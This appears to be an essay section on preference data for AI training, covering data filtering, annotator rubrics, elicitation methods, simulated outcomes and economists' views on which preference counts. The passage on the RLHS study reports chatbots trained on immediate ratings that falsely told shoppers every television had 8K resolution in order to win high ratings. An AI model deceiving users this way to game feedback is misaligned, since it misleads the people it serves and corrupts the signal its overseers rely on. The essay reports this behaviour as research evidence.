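Filtering often makes trained models score better. Gao, Li and colleagues (*Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, 2025) trained six reference models on random halves of a dataset and used them to predict the choices in the other halves. They called a pair difficult if the models gave its recorded choice a low probability. Dropping the more difficult half of one dataset and training on the rest in order of increasing difficulty raised win rates on a standard benchmark by 9 to 16% compared with ordinary direct preference optimization.

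They then tested whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled by reversing the labels on the hardest 40%. This didn't help, and they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. The test rules out labels that are mostly backwards, but it can't rule out guesses, since reversing random labels leaves them random. Larger models provide better evidence, because they made use of more of the difficult data. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. If the difficult pairs contained only noise, a larger model should have gained nothing from them.

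Other filters have given similar results. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) had a small language model label pairs from Anthropic's dataset and trained a larger one on the labels. On the harmlessness data, training on only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about gave a score of 72.3, compared with 67.4 for all its labels and 66.2 for the human labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models learned more from the clearer pairs in Anthropic's data than from the ambiguous ones.

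Most of these gains come from AI-made labels or AI evaluation, so they don't show that the excluded answers didn't reflect a preference. With human data, such a filter could also remove real preferences. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer candid replies and 20% prefer diplomatic ones, and the reference model learns these shares. The penalty is 0.22 for a typical majority choice and 1.61 for a minority one. Dropping the half of the data with the highest penalties would remove every minority judgment, however firmly held.

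Some large datasets are already filtered by agreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified judgments, then used it to filter a much larger pool. It kept about 5 million pairs whose labels matched the gold model and also matched either AI judges or the best current reward model. This is a sensible way to remove careless labels, but it doesn't test whether annotators are consistent with themselves, and it would probably exclude views that were rare among the verified judgments.

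Filtering by strength removes a different group of judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped ties and "slightly better" choices, which left only 291 of the 821 judgments. The reward model's reported accuracy therefore applies only to cases in which people felt strongly, and its accuracy on the rest is unknown.

Answers that express only a weak preference may still be useful. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of replies with nearly equal AI ratings harmed preference training, which can make both replies less likely when they are very similar. They got better results by training the model to imitate the higher-rated reply in each of these pairs and ignoring the other. This doesn't prove that the small difference in ratings was meaningful, because both replies may be good examples to imitate. Training on the lower-rated replies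 instead would show how much the rating contributed.

Developers can also learn from the strength of a preference without setting a cutoff. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons by a clue to strength, such as response time, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in reward. In simulations, the method matched the performance of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83% of the data. It compares response times only within each annotator, which accounts for people who are always quick. But if someone stopped reading halfway through a session, their fastest clicks would count as their strongest preferences.

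In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to remove careless answers without removing minority groups' answers. Their model assumes that each group has its own correct label for each item, and that an annotator either gives that label or answers at random. They tested it on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes a single correct label for everyone.

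The simulated annotators behaved as the model assumes, but real ones may not. Someone who disagrees with their own demographic group will look careless. Small groups also provide little evidence. If each item gets five answers and 20% of annotators belong to the minority, about a third of items will have no answer from the minority.

### Repairing the question

Removing annotators is a bad way to deal with a vague question. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and keeping disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. This rule is sound, but a developer has to know the source of the disagreement before applying it.

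Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing broad words with concrete rubrics and examples, or with separate questions about whether a reply is accurate, complete and clearly written. *Omni-Reward* (2025) attached a written criterion to every comparison, which proved hard to do well. During quality control, the researchers removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators could not agree on the preferred output. Agreement between annotators was substantial, at 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they were a small group of PhD students, and a more varied group might have read the criteria in more ways.

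Examples in a rubric make its instructions clearer, but they also influence how annotators judge borderline cases. An annotator may consider a request for a colleague's home address fairly mild if the rubric's example of a harmful request is about trafficking children, but may consider it serious if the example is about reading someone's diary. Developers could use several examples of varying severity and give annotators different sets to see how much the ratings change.

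A rubric also prescribes how annotators should judge, so their answers no longer reflect what they prefer. That is fine for a safety policy the developer is prepared to defend, but the developer shouldn't describe the results as the public's values.

### Helping people form a judgment

Better elicitation is meant to improve the annotator's own judgment instead of replacing it with a rule. It is similar in aim to the "building code" that Payne, Bettman and Schkade proposed in 1999.

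One method is to ask about each quality separately. Suppose an annotator gives the calm reply 9 for support and 4 for information, and the reply with a dozen facts 3 for support and 9 for information. These scores are probably steadier than one overall verdict, because the annotator no longer has to decide which quality matters more. But someone still has to weight the qualities, and the calm reply scores higher overall only if support gets more than about 45% of the weight. If the developer sets the weights, the company makes the hardest part of the judgment instead of the annotator.

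Asking for reasons before the choice might also make people think, but it can make them think about the wrong things. In an experiment published in 1993 by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than students who chose without doing so. Annotators who have to justify a choice may favour qualities that are easy to put into words. For example, "it has twelve tips" is easier to write than an explanation of why the other reply is calming.

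Deliberation gives people time, information or other people's arguments. Ghafouri and colleagues expect that it may help unsettled preferences settle. An annotator could learn of a consideration they had missed, such as how a refusal to discuss gun control looks to someone who has lost a relative. But a group could also follow its most confident member, and the members' answers are no longer independent after a discussion. If five answers have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

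The best experimental evidence concerns showing people the consequences before they give feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which televisions have it. If the customer rates the conversation immediately, the chatbot can earn a high rating by claiming that they all do. *RLHS* instead uses an AI model to simulate the purchase and its outcome before anyone gives feedback.

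Researchers compared chatbots trained on immediate feedback with chatbots trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people used the chatbots, half with each kind. Participants rated their chatbot after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
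|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Measured benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots got almost the same first ratings, although one was misleading people and the other mostly wasn't. Asking customers to rate the chatbots again would not have exposed the problem, because those who still believed the false claim would have given the same rating. They had a clear preference and understood the question, but they were wrong about the facts. This case doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of answer.

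The human test is strong evidence that the trained chatbots differed, but the training feedback came from a large language model simulating customers. The experiment also gave participants their requirements, so it was clear from the outcome whether a purchase had succeeded. A simulation helps much less when a user asks whether to take a job abroad against their parents' wishes. It would have to predict how the user will feel years later, and two plausible simulations could lead an annotator to opposite judgments.

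### Which answer should count

All these methods influence the answers they are supposed to improve. A different response can win depending on whether people are asked about support and information separately, asked for reasons, or shown a simulated outcome. If people construct their preferences while answering, there is no earlier preference to check the methods against.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way around this in 2009. They work with the choices themselves instead of looking for a hidden true preference. A counts as better than B for a person if they never choose B when A is available, whatever the wording, order or other circumstances. When the choices conflict, the method gives no ranking. In the worked example, it would rank the two replies for the 30 stable annotators but not for the 20 whose choices changed with the wording.

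The method also lets an analyst disregard choices made when people misunderstood their options. This would justify ignoring a shopper's first rating because the shopper mistakenly thought the television had 8K resolution. But the method gives no reason to prefer either wording in the gun control case, because neither misleads anyone about the facts.

This is an honest way to handle conflicting answers, but it is strict. It makes no allowance for random variation, so a single slip can remove a ranking. An annotator who chooses A 90% of the time has a 59% chance of choosing it in all of five tests and a 35% chance in all of ten, so running more tests leaves fewer preferences. A practical version would have to tolerate some inconsistency, and the developer would have to decide how much.

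In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned a more ambitious approach, in which many economists try to "purify" people's choices by working out what they would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control. They argue that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that psychological errors distort, and they see no good reason to believe in such an agent. Someone who reasons perfectly might still want cake more when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and that would not be a mistake in reasoning.

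The same applies to an annotator who finds a chatbot's refusal balanced after thinking about fairness and evasive after thinking about candour. More time and better information might never settle the matter, because the annotator has no error to correct. A developer who calls the answer given after deliberation the "true" preference is making an assumption that Infante and colleagues reject.

Despite their criticism, some methods are easier to defend than others. The developer of a shopping assistant can defend ratings given after the outcome, because customers wanted a particular product and the outcome shows whether they got it. The developer of a chatbot that discusses gun control has no such outcome. They could ask some annotators about fairness first and others about candour first, and train with confidence only on comparisons where both groups prefer the same response. For the remaining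 comparisons, someone at the company has to choose which procedure counts, and users can challenge that choice only if the company publishes it.
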